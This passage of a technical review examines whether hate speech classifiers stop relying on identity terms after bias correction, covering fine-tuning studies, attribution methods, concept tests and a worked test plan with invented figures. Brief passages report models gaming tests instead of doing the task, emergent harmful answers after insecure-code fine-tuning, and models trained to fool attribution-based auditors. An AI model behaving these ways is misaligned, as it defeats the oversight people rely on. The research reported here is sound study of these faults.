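The remedy, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the ordinary loss on clean pictures:

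L = L_clean(θ) + E|1 − L_box(θ(t))| + (1/K) Σ ‖m_k,box − m_k,clean‖²

The second term takes random points on the straight path between the new and the old weights, mostly near the middle, and pushes the loss on pictures with boxes towards 1 at those points. This builds a barrier between the new network and the old one. The third term penalises the difference between the network's average internal features for each of the K classes with and without the box (m_k,box and m_k,clean).

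Each term compensates for a weakness in the other. Without the barrier term, accuracy with a randomly placed box was still 69.3% on CIFAR-10, but on a harder dataset with 100 classes it was 17.5%, compared with 36.4% for the full method. Without the term that matches the features, some networks began to treat the cue as evidence against the class it indicated. On one dataset, such a network classified 74.2% of pictures correctly without the cue but only 40.4% with a correct cue. A hate speech classifier would make the same kind of mistake if it learned to treat "Muslim" as evidence that a post is harmless.

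Lubana and colleagues describe the resulting networks as completely invariant to the cue. This is roughly true for CIFAR-10. But on the dataset with 100 classes, when 90% of the original pictures had the cue, accuracy was 28.5% without the cue and 72.9% with a correct cue. The method also needs pictures that contain the cue, so a developer who has only a downloaded model may not be able to use it.

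### Whether the result applies to text

Applying these results to identity terms assumes, among other things, that the later data don't contain the cue. But almost any large collection of posts contains words like "women" and "Muslim", and if most posts with those words are harmless, training works against the shortcut, as in the logistic example. The passages Dixon and colleagues added worked this way. The image result is more relevant to terms that rarely occur in the new data. A classifier that treats "Sikh" as a sign of hate could keep doing so after fine-tuning on posts that never mention Sikhs.

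The same distinction may explain why last-layer retraining did so poorly here. Kirichenko and colleagues used balanced data in which the spurious feature was present but no longer predicted the label. The clean pictures had no boxes, so the new layer could not learn from them that the box was uninformative.

Another assumption is that the cue is irrelevant. This holds for the box, which never affects what the picture shows, but a classifier often needs the identity term to tell whether a sentence attacks a group. Making the features of hateful posts the same with and without identity terms could therefore remove information the classifier needs.

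It is also unclear how often fine-tuned text classifiers stay linearly connected. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT many times, changing only the order of the data and the random starting values of the last layer. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Given "The dog scared the cat", it follows that "The cat was scared by the dog", but not that "The dog was scared by the cat", although both share most of their words with the original. Some of the models relied on shared words and would tend to accept both.

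Models that relied on this shortcut were linearly connected to each other, as were models that avoided it, but barriers separated the two groups. This supports the link between barriers and mechanisms. It also shows that fine-tuning text classifiers from the same start can lead them into separate regions, which earlier work on images had not found. In a paraphrase task, further training on the same data moved some models near the boundary out of the shortcut region, while those near its centre moved deeper into it. Juneja and colleagues did not continue training on cleaner data, which might still have moved models out of the shortcut region.

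*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) reports a partial test on larger language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Africa and Mani taught the models a shortcut in restaurant reviews, where the word "ambiance" went with ratings of 3 or 4, and reversed this link in the test data. They then trained the models further on the models' own labels, using several methods meant to make answers more consistent. The shortcut weakened in 50% of 173 runs, and none of these methods changed the error rate by as much as 4 percentage points on average.

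Two other methods train a model to respond to a prompt that contains a misleading cue as it would to the same prompt without the cue. The method that compares answers reduced the shortcut in 14 of 20 runs, and the method that compares internal activations reduced it in 6 of 20. Neither result is clearly different from chance, although both methods reduced another fault, gaming the test instead of doing the task, in at least 19 of 20 runs. The labels in these experiments came from models that had already learned the shortcut, so the results are relevant to platforms that adapt a classifier by training it on its own predictions.

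### Fine-tuning a corrected classifier

Jin and colleagues, who also tried erasing identity terms from a pre-trained model, studied whether a bias correction survives further training. They divided the Gab data into two halves. They trained RoBERTa on one half with a penalty on the occlusion scores of 25 identity terms, then replaced its last layer and fine-tuned it on the other half without the penalty. The table compares this model with others that they fine-tuned on the second half. A lower false positive rate difference (FPRD) is better.

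| Training | F1 on Gab | FPRD on Gab posts | FPRD on templates | Accuracy on news text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half only, no penalty | 37.9% | 35.6 | 21.5 | 68.6% |
| Second half only, with penalty | 38.1% | 18.7 | 4.8 | 84.1% |
| First half without penalty, then second half | 42.4% | 37.4 | 17.7 | 75.4% |
| First half with penalty, then second half | 43.8% | 34.3 | 10.0 | 81.4% |

On the template sentences, the earlier correction lowered FPRD from 17.7 to 10.0 after ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss of F1. A penalty during the final training lowered it to 4.8. On real Gab posts, the earlier correction made little difference (34.3 instead of 37.4), while the penalty halved FPRD. The test half had only about 670 posts to cover 25 terms, so the Gab figures are noisy and leave open whether much of the correction carried over to real posts.

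The penalty's benefit shrank when the fine-tuning data came from another forum. After source training on Stormfront and fine-tuning on Gab, the template FPRD was 14.0 without the earlier penalty and 12.2 with it. The standard deviation with the penalty was 3.3, so the difference could easily be chance. A model with no source training had an FPRD of 20.0, so most of the improvement came from the Stormfront training itself rather than the penalty. When the model was trained on Gab first and then fine-tuned on Stormfront, the penalty lowered FPRD from 8.3 to 6.9 and raised accuracy on news text from 77.0% to 81.2%.

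Jin and colleagues also corrected source models for identity-term and dialect bias together. When they trained models on Stormfront and a collection of tweets, then fine-tuned them on Gab, the template FPRD was 12.4 without corrections and 12.3 with penalties for both biases. Using adversarial training for the dialect bias instead raised FPRD to 21.3, slightly worse than with no source training. But when they trained on Gab and the tweets, then fine-tuned on Stormfront, both versions helped, lowering FPRD from 11.0 to 8.4 and 8.9, respectively.

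Fine-tuning on Gab may overwrite more of an earlier correction than fine-tuning on Stormfront does. Gab has nearly three times as many training posts, and its shortcut is stronger, since ordinary training on it produces a higher FPRD.

Developers who can apply a penalty during the final training should do so even if the source model was already trained with one. When models were fine-tuned on Gab with the penalty, FPRD was 4.2 starting from the plain pre-trained model and 3.4 starting from a corrected Stormfront model. Starting from the corrected model also raised accuracy on news text from 81.2% to 89.3%, though the 81.2% figure varied widely between runs. Starting from a corrected Gab model didn't help when fine-tuning on Stormfront.

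### Why some of the correction survives

Jin and colleagues tried two ways to protect the corrected weights from being eroded by later training. In one, they froze the whole encoder, so that fine-tuning could change only the new last layer. In the other, they added a penalty on how far the encoder's weights moved from their corrected values. The table gives F1 on the later data, FPRD on the templates and accuracy on news text.

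| Treatment of the corrected encoder | Stormfront to Gab | Gab to Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | F1 49.9%, FPRD 12.2, news 75.3% | F1 56.4%, FPRD 6.9, news 81.2% |
| Penalty on moving | F1 49.3%, FPRD 14.2, news 71.9% | F1 55.8%, FPRD 6.7, news 80.4% |
| Frozen | F1 45.4%, FPRD 7.8, news 84.5% | F1 47.3%, FPRD 8.2, news 64.6% |

Freezing weights preserved more of the correction on Gab but lowered F1 by 4.5 points. On Stormfront, it did worse on every measure. Penalizing changes to the weights had little effect on either dataset.

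Freezing the encoder can fail because the new last layer still learns from uncorrected data and can give a high weight to features that encode group mentions. This may be even more likely when the encoder can't develop better features for the new posts. Jin and colleagues similarly suggest that freezing limits what the model can express and so favours simple, spurious patterns.

To find out why ordinary fine-tuning preserved some of the correction, they measured the gradient of the identity terms' attribution φ, which shows how sensitive the attribution is to changes in the encoder's weights. A small training step Δθ changes the attribution by approximately

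Δφ ≈ ∇φ · Δθ

A training step of length 0.1 can change a term's attribution by at most about 0.2 if the attribution's gradient has length 2, and by at most about 0.02 if the gradient has length 0.2. In the corrected model, both the attribution and its gradient were smaller than in the uncorrected one, and they remained small throughout fine-tuning. The penalty had apparently moved the network to a region where ordinary training steps hardly changed how much the terms contributed. A logistic model has no such region, because a term's attribution in that model is always equally sensitive to a change in the term's weight.

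When training with a penalty has converged, the gradients of the ordinary loss and the penalty cancel out. If both gradients are small, removing the penalty should change little. But they cancel only on the data the developer used to correct the model. New data can produce a different gradient, which would be consistent with the smaller benefit when the forum changed.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Jin and colleagues measured attributions with occlusion, the same method they had used to compute the penalty, and a model with low occlusion scores can still rely on identity terms in other ways.

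### Correcting the pre-trained model

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found little evidence that developers can correct a language model once, before anyone fine-tunes it for a particular task. They altered RoBERTa by adding random noise to its word representations, skipping pre-training altogether, or using a mathematical procedure to remove bias from the representations. They then fine-tuned it either on Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia comments or on online biographies, from which it had to predict a person's occupation.

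The procedure reduced the pre-trained model's tendency to link occupations with "he" or "she", but after fine-tuning on the biographies, the disparities were almost the same as before. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

In toxicity classification, noise or the lack of pre-training modestly lowered the typical bias against identity terms but did not reduce the largest biases, such as the one against "gay". The classifier without pre-training was also much less accurate (67.4% instead of 94.3%), so it isn't a good alternative.

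A regression linked most of the remaining bias to the fine-tuning data. To measure the pre-trained model's bias against a group, Steed and colleagues had it complete short sentences about members of the group and scored how negative the words were. An increase of one standard deviation in this score was associated with a 3.7% higher false positive rate. A 10% increase in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic in the fine-tuning data was associated with a 6.3% higher rate.

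Removing identity terms from the fine-tuning data did not solve the problem. When the researchers dropped every comment that mentioned a listed identity, pre-trained RoBERTa's pattern of bias across terms still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern. Without pre-training, the correlation was only 0.09. They suspect that RoBERTa had learned from its pre-training text that "gay" often appears as an insult, and that fine-tuning data with no comments about gay people would not contradict this.

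A correlation near 1 means the same terms have the highest error rates, but all of the rates could still have fallen. Among the pre-trained models, a 10% reduction in mentions of a term was associated with a 7.2% lower false positive rate. Removing the comments may therefore have weakened the bias even though the ranking of the terms hardly changed.

Steed and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those of Jin and colleagues, since both found that later fine-tuning can overwrite earlier bias. However, Steed and colleagues corrected a general-purpose model, whereas Jin and colleagues first trained a hate speech classifier and penalised its use of identity terms. The encoder they passed on had therefore already learned to detect hate while relying less on those terms.

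Changing the pre-trained model can also help. When Jin and colleagues set the model's representations of the identity terms to zero before fine-tuning on Gab, template FPRD fell from 20.0 to 12.0 and accuracy on news text rose from 72.1% to 83.2%. But F1 fell from 49.6% to 43.8%, a larger loss than most platforms would want to accept.

### Freezing only the correction

Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023) address the problem in *PEFTDebias* by storing the correction in a small set of extra parameters. They train these parameters on text with group names swapped, add them to BERT, and freeze them while the rest of the network learns the new task. One version, prompt tuning, adds a few trainable vectors that the network processes with the text.

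| Method | F1 on Gab | FPRD on Gab posts | FPRD on templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8% | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| All weights corrected first, none frozen | 62.5% | 1.07 | 0.08 |
| Correction in frozen prompt vectors | 67.2% | 0.54 | 0.01 |

Correcting all the weights gave no benefit after fine-tuning, as Steed and colleagues' results would suggest. The frozen vectors nearly halved the false positive rate difference (FPRD) on Gab posts but lowered F1 by 1.6 points. The template results are uninformative because the ordinary model's FPRD was already almost zero.

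The correction did not carry over well. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the extra parameters on Gab and reused them, frozen, on another hate speech dataset, FPRD was between 0.31 and 0.34, compared with 0.34 for ordinary fine-tuning. They describe the two as comparable, which is disappointing for a method meant to reduce bias. Freezing the correction doesn't stop the other weights from learning the shortcut from the new data, so the extra parameters would have to counteract whatever the rest of the network learned.

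### Evidence from larger language models

Instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests, seems to leave many of its earlier associations in place. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared two models before and after instruction tuning, using sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two occupations. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often a model chose it for "he" than for "she". These differences followed nearly the same pattern across occupations before and after tuning, with correlations of 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B. The average size of the bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 percentage points for Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 for Falcon.

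The size of the bias matters more here than the correlations. In another test, Sivakumar and colleagues put 100 examples that contradicted the stereotypes into the prompt of Llama 3 8B. The average bias fell from 27.8 to 15.1 points, but its pattern still correlated at 0.91 with the original. These results concern gender and occupations, so they are only indirect evidence about hate speech.

Further training can also make bias worse. In *RobustDebias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) report that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social biases in BERT models, much as fine-tuning on Gab usually raised FPRD in Yao and colleagues' experiments. They propose a form of distributionally robust optimization to prevent this. The outcome may depend on the task as well as the data. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025)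 compared three post-training methods for language models, with spurious correlation set at 10% or 90%. Performance often, but not always, fell at the higher level, and no method was best on every task.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes such failures to the training signal, because gradient updates can't separate what makes a task learnable from what merely accompanies it. In one test, fine-tuning a coding model with 32 billion parameters on insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The proposed method, which needs no labels for the unwanted pattern, removed all of these answers and kept 98% of what the model had gained on the coding task. Reliance on an identity term is harder to remove, since a classifier needs to keep some of the information the term carries.

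The effect of fine-tuning on bias can also depend on whether the model judges texts singly or in pairs. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning lowered overall dialect bias when a model judged one text at a time. When the model compared two texts, the bias fell for traits such as rudeness and aggression but rose for others, including intelligence, politeness and laziness.

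## Testing whether a refined model has stopped relying on identity terms

At least one measure of bias usually improves after refinement. The classifier may have begun to classify text containing identity terms by its context, but it may also be flagging less text of every kind, or ignoring only the words on a particular list. To tell these possibilities apart, a tester has to decide beforehand what would count as success.

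### A criterion for success

A refined classifier has stopped relying on identity terms if it meets these conditions:

- In the same context, replacing the group changes the verdict only if it changes the correct label.
- The classifier still catches hateful uses of the terms.
- Both of these hold for terms and kinds of text that the developer did not use in the refinement.

A tester can replace the identity term in a sentence and check whether the classifier's verdict changes only when it should. "My Muslim neighbours brought us dinner" should get the same verdict if "Sikh" or "new" replaces "Muslim", because all three versions are harmless. "Muslims belong in a zoo" should get the same verdict with "Jews", which is equally hateful, and a different one with "penguins". Replacements that don't name a group are important because a classifier that flags every mention of any group would pass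 if the tester only exchanged one group for another. That classifier would fail when "new" replaced "Muslim", and one that flags everything would fail when "penguins" replaced "Muslims".

The test needs hateful examples because a classifier that flags nothing would pass a test that only checks whether every version of a harmless sentence gets the same verdict. It also needs unfamiliar terms and texts, since a classifier can learn to discount only the identity terms on the list used to refine it. Kennedy and colleagues' New York Times documents, for example, cover a new domain but not hateful uses or unlisted terms.

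A tester should report scores as well as verdicts, because a swap that moves a score from 0.3 to 0.6 changes the verdict at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.65.

### Removing a word and swapping it

Many tests hide the identity term and record how much the score changes. Others replace it with a term for another group. The two kinds of test can give completely different results, as the table shows with invented probabilities from two classifiers for the dinner sentence.

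| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with "Muslim" | 60% | 45% |
| Score with "Christian" | 60% | 5% |
| Score with the term hidden | 10% | 40% |
| Change when the tester hides "Muslim" | 50 points | 5 points |
| Change when "Christian" replaces "Muslim" | 0 points | 40 points |

Classifier A treats any group name as a sign of hate, which only the removal test reveals. Classifier B scores a sentence very differently depending on whether it names Muslims or Christians, but the score happens to stay almost as high when "Muslim" is hidden.

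A large change in score after removing an identity term isn't always a fault, since a classifier needs the word "Muslims" to recognise the zoo sentence as hateful. Removal also makes the text unlike the training data, so the new score may not mean much. Swapping in another term keeps the sentence natural, but someone has to check that the new version deserves the same label.

Testing with swaps alone can also give too favourable a picture. Wang and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on swapped copies from two datasets, training each model on each dataset once for race alone and once for race, gender and religion together. In all eight cases, individual unfairness for race fell but the disparity in false positive rates rose. For religion, that disparity shrank in seven of the eight. The comparisons are not independent, because they share test comments, but they suggest that training on swapped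 copies affects errors differently for different kinds of identity.

### Attributions as evidence

Swapping requires a suitable replacement for each term, while attributions need only the original text. Wang and colleagues tested how far attributions can replace swaps. They compared 16 variants of attribution methods on fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models and on three prompted language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (one Llama 3.2 and two Qwen3 models). They examined whether attributions could be used to identify a model's biased predictions, choose the fairest of several models, and reduce bias during training.

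To find biased predictions, they took the largest attribution of any identity term in each comment, ignoring its sign, and measured how strongly it correlated with the comment's individual unfairness. They calculated the correlation separately for each combination of group and predicted class, then averaged the absolute values. The table gives some of the results for race.

| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
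|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

KernelSHAP estimates a word's contribution from many copies of the text with different words missing. The two gradient variants differ only in how they combine the scores for the numbers that represent a word. One takes the mean of the scores, and the other takes their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the scores are 3 and −3, the mean is 0 but the L2 norm is about 4.2, so the mean can miss a strong influence whose parts have opposite signs.

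Even the best correlation for BERT, 0.66, accounts for only about 44% of the variation in individual unfairness, and the best for Qwen3-4B accounts for about 10%. Attributions are therefore a reasonable way to choose which predictions to inspect, but they are weak evidence about whether any single prediction is unfair.

Ranking predictions by the L2 gradient of their identity terms separated unfair predictions from fair ones much more clearly than asking a language model whether they were biased. Qwen3-4B flagged 86 of its own 4,000 predictions as influenced by stereotypes, and their average individual unfairness was 0.065, compared with 2.59 for the rest. The larger GPT-OSS-120B did better on the same predictions. The 399 it flagged averaged 4.42, and the others averaged 2.35. With the gradient ranking, the top half averaged 5.02 and the bottom half 0.09.

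Part of that success may come from the L2 gradient finding the predictions that the model is least sure of, whether or not they depend on identity terms. When a model is almost certain of its prediction, the gradient tends to be small for every word, and no small edit changes the probability much. Wang and colleagues got their best results from raw attribution scores rather than normalised ones, which fits this explanation. A tester could check it by comparing identity swaps with edits to unrelated words.

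Attributions also helped people spot unfair predictions to some extent. In a small study, annotators used attributions for 48 comments to rate how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated at 0.43 with individual unfairness when they saw absolute occlusion scores, but at −0.08 when they saw scores from one of the gradient methods. The method they found easiest to interpret gave a correlation of only 0.12. These figures are rough because there were so few comments, but they suggest that the explanation that looks clearest may not be the best at revealing bias.

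A method's faithfulness, or how well its scores predict the effect of masking words, did not reliably indicate how well those scores track individual unfairness either. DecompX, the most faithful method for BERT, had a correlation of 0.40 with individual unfairness, lower than several less faithful methods. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that faithfulness is measured by masking words and individual unfairness by swapping them.

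### Choosing between models

Attributions did much worse at identifying the fairest of several models, which is what a developer usually wants to know. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each encoder, one ordinary and six trained with different methods of reducing bias, and four prompts for each language model. They ranked the versions by the average attribution of identity terms on 500 validation comments (200 for religion) and compared this with the ranking by individual unfairness on the test set.

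No attribution method consistently did as well as swapping the groups in the same validation comments and measuring the change. For the language models, the swaps gave the same ranking as the test set. Attributions also often take more computing time, so there is little reason to use them for this purpose.

Attributions can be unreliable for comparing models even when they are reliable within one model, because refinement changes the attributions. If version A gives identity terms an average score of 0.1 and version B gives them 0.3, version A may depend on them less, or it may depend on them in a way that the attribution method doesn't detect.

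Group disparities were even harder to predict. Neither the attributions nor the disparities measured on the validation comments predicted how the models would rank by disparity on the test set any better than chance. A developer who picks the version with the smallest gap in error rates on a few hundred comments may therefore do no better than one who picks at random.

Attributions did help as a training signal. Penalizing them led to consistently smaller gaps between groups in the rate of missed toxic comments, usually with little loss of accuracy. For religion, it also narrowed the other gaps in error rates.

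### Models that hide their reliance

A more serious objection to attributions is that a model can learn to produce reassuring ones. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues showed this in *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (2020) with neural networks trained on tables of personal data, such as credit records. They retrained each network to lower the apparent importance of a sensitive feature such as gender. Six attribution methods then ranked the feature far lower, while accuracy changed little. Across four datasets, some measures of unfairness fell and others rose, so the networks did not become consistently fairer.

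In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that used only race to make decisions on real data, yet LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, did not list race as important. Wang and colleagues cite similar work on attention weights by Pruthi and colleagues (2020).

These studies assume someone who wants to deceive an auditor, but they also matter for honest developers. The penalty that Dimanov and colleagues used to conceal unfairness closely resembles the penalties other researchers use to reduce it, and the penalty's effect on training doesn't depend on what the developer intends.

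Dimanov and colleagues also give an example in which the attribution is correct but misleading. A model classifies five people without using their age. Its one mistake is on the only young person, so its accuracy is 0% for young people and 100% for everyone else. Something similar could happen in a hate speech classifier if the model ignored "Muslim" but treated "mosque" as a sign of hate. The attribution for "Muslim" would be zero, but the model would still wrongly flag some harmless posts by and about Muslims.

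More encouragingly, Wang and colleagues found that occlusion still identified unfair predictions after training with a penalty. Most of the L2 methods also worked about as well as before, though Integrated Gradients got worse when the penalty was also based on gradients. Wang and colleagues suggest that Dimanov and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they looked only at the size of the attributions. Attributions can shrink a great deal and still be larger for the predictions that depend most on identity.

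However, Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to make the model both fair and accurate. They did not test models trained to conceal bias, and they acknowledge that their findings may not hold against deliberate manipulation. A swap test on ordinary posts is harder to evade because it measures the predictions themselves.

### Testing for a concept

Classifiers can also rely too much on a combination of ideas that no single word captures. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) studied one such concept, describing a protected group with negative emotion. It often occurs in hate speech, but also when people object to hate speech. They asked whether a classifier labels text as abusive whenever the concept is present, regardless of context.

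They first paired two kinds of sentence from HateCheck, with 140 examples of each. The hateful ones include "[identity] are disgusting", and the harmless ones include "You have to stop calling [identity] disgusting". They tested three RoBERTa classifiers, named after the data that each had learned from, and measured accuracy at every possible threshold:

false sufficiency = 1 − area under the curve of accuracy against threshold

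With equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences, this works out as

false sufficiency = ½ − ½ × (mean score of hateful sentences − mean score of harmless sentences)

A value of 0.5 therefore means that the classifier gives both kinds of sentence the same average score. TweetEval had a false sufficiency of 0.50, so its average score was the same for sentences that call a group disgusting and sentences that object to doing so. Jigsaw, the best of the three at 0.40, scored the hateful sentences only 20 percentage points higher on average.

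A weakness of the measure is that it doesn't take the classification threshold into account. A classifier that gave every hateful sentence 0.6 and every harmless one 0.4 would separate them perfectly at a threshold of 0.5, but its false sufficiency would also be 0.40. Leaving out the threshold is reasonable if nobody knows which one a platform will use, but a platform with a fixed threshold should check its errors at that threshold.

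Nejadgholi and colleagues wanted a test that would work without labelled examples. They generated short sentences that express the concept, such as "Muslims are disgusting", and trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish the network's internal representations of these sentences from those of random tweets. This gives a direction v in the network's internal space that points towards the concept. For each of 2,000 other tweets x, they calculated how fast the raw score for abuse, h, rises as the tweet's representation moves in that direction:

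S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

The direction score is the share of tweets for which S is positive. The magnitude score is the sum of the positive values of S divided by the total number of tweets. If four tweets have S values of 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2, the direction score is 0.75 and the magnitude score is 0.6 / 4 = 0.15. The researchers repeated the procedure with random tweets in place of the concept sentences to see what scores would arise without a real concept.

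| Classifier | False sufficiency | Direction (random concept) | Magnitude (random concept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) |
| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) |

TweetEval is the worst classifier by both approaches. But a second experiment, which used groups such as teachers and neighbours and separated the emotions, shows how the concept test can miss a problem. For anger, Civil Comments had a false sufficiency of 0.35, almost as bad as TweetEval's 0.36, yet its magnitude score was 0.02, compared with 0.17 for TweetEval. The labelled sentences for each emotion came from only ten templates, so either result could be unrepresentative.

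Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend using their scores only to compare classifiers, and warn that a model with a good result can still have flaws. To test reliance on identity terms alone, a developer could define the concept as neutral mentions of a group, such as "Muslims live here", and compare a classifier before and after refinement. Nejadgholi and colleagues did not try this, and the comparison might have the same problem as attributions, since refinement can change how a network represents the concept.

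### Editing the text and measuring the effect

Hiding a word leaves a gap in the text, and swapping it works only when the word has an obvious replacement. Ravuru and Srivastava's program, UNMASK, instead has a language model rewrite each text without the suspected shortcut. Its test on comments released by Borkan and colleagues started with 5,000 comments, half toxic and half harmless.

OpenAI's GPT-4o read the comments in small batches, without their labels, and proposed 1,695 patterns, each with code to detect it. One pattern is whether a comment contains a racial or ethnic identifier. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 223 patterns.

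To find patterns linked to a label, UNMASK tested every pattern on 70% of the comments, with a correction for the large number of tests, and then again on the other 30%. A pattern had to multiply the odds of a label by at least 1.5 both times. From those that passed, the program chose ten that combined a strong link with wide coverage and high precision.

A pattern can be linked to a label in the data without the classifier using that link. UNMASK therefore looked at comments that contained a pattern but had the opposite label, such as harmless comments with a racial identifier, and checked whether the classifier labeled them toxic more often than comments without the pattern. All ten patterns passed this screening for both BERT and RoBERTa. The result is only suggestive, because comments with racial identifiers may differ from others in many ways.

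The last step was the edit. GPT-4o rewrote a comment to remove the pattern with as few changes as possible while preserving its label. The pattern's own code verified the removal, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the label was still correct. If an edit failed, GPT-4o received feedback and tried again. For each accepted pair, UNMASK calculated

Δp = p(edited text) − p(original text)

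where p is the classifier's probability for the label linked to the pattern. Suppose the probabilities of toxicity for three comments fall from 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The changes are −0.4, −0.1 and −0.4, for an average of −0.3. UNMASK counts a pattern as a shortcut if the average fall is more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

| Pattern | Average change, BERT | Average change, RoBERTa |
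|---|---|---|
| Religious words | −43.0 points | −42.6 points |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 points | −47.8 points |
| Sexual orientation terms | −49.4 points | −47.6 points |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 points | −40.1 points |
| Interjections | −24.3 points | −28.4 points |
| Insults such as "idiot" | −66.8 points | −65.6 points |

These effects are much too large to attribute to identity terms alone. When a comment contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the figure for racial identifiers may include the effect of deleting an insult. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the figures as upper bounds. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, all ten patterns except interjections still had a significant effect on BERT.

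The edits may also have made some comments less toxic, in which case a lower score would be appropriate. BERT's scores fell by an average of 48.5 points, so the original comments must have averaged at least 48.5%, and BERT must have classified many of them as toxic. In a toxic comment about a racial group, the identifier may be part of what makes it toxic. A human reviewer found that the label was still correct in 49 of 50 edited comments, but a comment can become much milder and still be toxic.

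Insults have the largest effect in the table, and they are good evidence of toxicity. The edits can show that a classifier depends on a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether it should.

UNMASK can also miss a shortcut if there are too few edits. In a task where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, the pattern most strongly linked to a label raised that label's odds tenfold but failed the edit test on both BERT and RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that, with only 27 pairs available, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

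They also repeated the measurement on BERT after refinement, apparently on the same sentence task. Retraining the last layer reduced the average effect by 62%, leaving more than a third of the original dependence. It also cut BERT's worst-group accuracy on that task from 62.1% to 37.9%. A classifier can therefore respond less to edits and still get worse, so a tester needs to measure both its response to edits and its worst-group accuracy.

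### A test plan for one classifier

Suppose a developer has trained BERT on Gab posts and refined it with an attribution penalty on 25 identity terms, and a newspaper wants to use the model on readers' comments. The plan below combines swaps with the checks that the earlier results show are needed. All the numbers in it are invented.

Before the refinement, the tester sets aside identity terms that the developer must not use, such as "Sikh", "refugee" and "disabled". Some of them should be unlike the terms being penalized, because a penalty can carry over to closely related words.

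The tester collects 400 harmless sentences that mention a group from the newspaper's comments and 400 from Gab. Each sentence gets one version with a listed group, one with a held-out group, and one with a word that names no group, such as "new". A fourth version keeps the group and changes an unrelated word, such as "dinner" to "lunch", to show how often any small edit changes the classifier's verdict. People read every version and drop those that sound odd or deserve a different label.

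**Hateful controls.** Another 400 sentences from each source attack a group. Some contain no slurs, and some target the held-out groups. The tester also adds pairs such as "[identity] are disgusting" and "You have to stop calling [identity] disgusting", because a classifier that judges context should label them differently.

The developer trains five unrefined and five refined classifiers, using the same five random seeds for both. The tester then uses separate data to set each model's threshold so that all ten flag the same share of ordinary comments. Otherwise, a refined model could appear less biased just because it flags fewer comments.

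For each harmless sentence, the tester records whether the classification differs between its versions and the largest difference in score, because differences can cancel out in an average. The tester also measures recall on the hateful sentences and the false positive rate for each group on unedited comments.

The table gives the results on the newspaper's comments for one pair of models. For both listed and held-out terms, a verdict counts as changed if it differs from the verdict on the original sentence. The 95% confidence intervals treat each sentence and its versions as one observation, because the versions are not independent.

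| | Ordinary | Refined | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes, listed terms | 24% | 6% | −18.0 points (−22.2 to −13.8) |
| Verdict changes, held-out terms | 23% | 17% | −6.0 points (−10.2 to −1.8) |
| Verdict changes, unrelated word | 4% | 4% | 0.0 points (−2.0 to 2.0) |
| Hateful sentences caught | 75% | 73% | −2.0 points (−4.8 to 0.8) |

For the listed terms, the refined classifier's rate is close to the 4% that any small edit produces. The held-out terms also seem to have improved, but this comparison covers only one pair of models. Suppose the changes for held-out terms across all five pairs are −6, −1, −9, 2 and −4 points. The mean is −3.6, with a 95% interval from −8.9 to 1.7, so the improvement may be due to the random seed. If the changes for the listed terms are −18, −15, −20, −17 and −19 points, the interval is −20.2 to −15.4, which leaves little doubt that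 the classifier improved on those terms.

The result for hateful sentences is inconclusive because the interval includes both zero and a loss of almost five points. If the newspaper can accept a loss of at most three points, the tester needs more hateful sentences before concluding that the refinement preserved detection.

Taken together, these results would suggest that the classifier has learned to disregard the 25 words and still relies on other identity terms. Other combinations would have different explanations:

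| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Verdicts become stable for all terms, but recall falls | The classifier ignores the group even where it needs it to recognise hate |
| Verdicts become stable on Gab but not on the newspaper's comments | The correction depends on the kind of text used for refinement |
| Exchanging groups has no effect, but replacing a group with "new" changes verdicts | The classifier treats any mention of a group as a warning sign |
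| Swaps have no effect, but false positive rates still differ between groups | Other words, topics, dialect or faulty labels cause the remaining errors |
| Verdicts are stable and recall is unchanged, but only for some seeds | The method works unreliably, so the developer should test the exact model that the newspaper will use |
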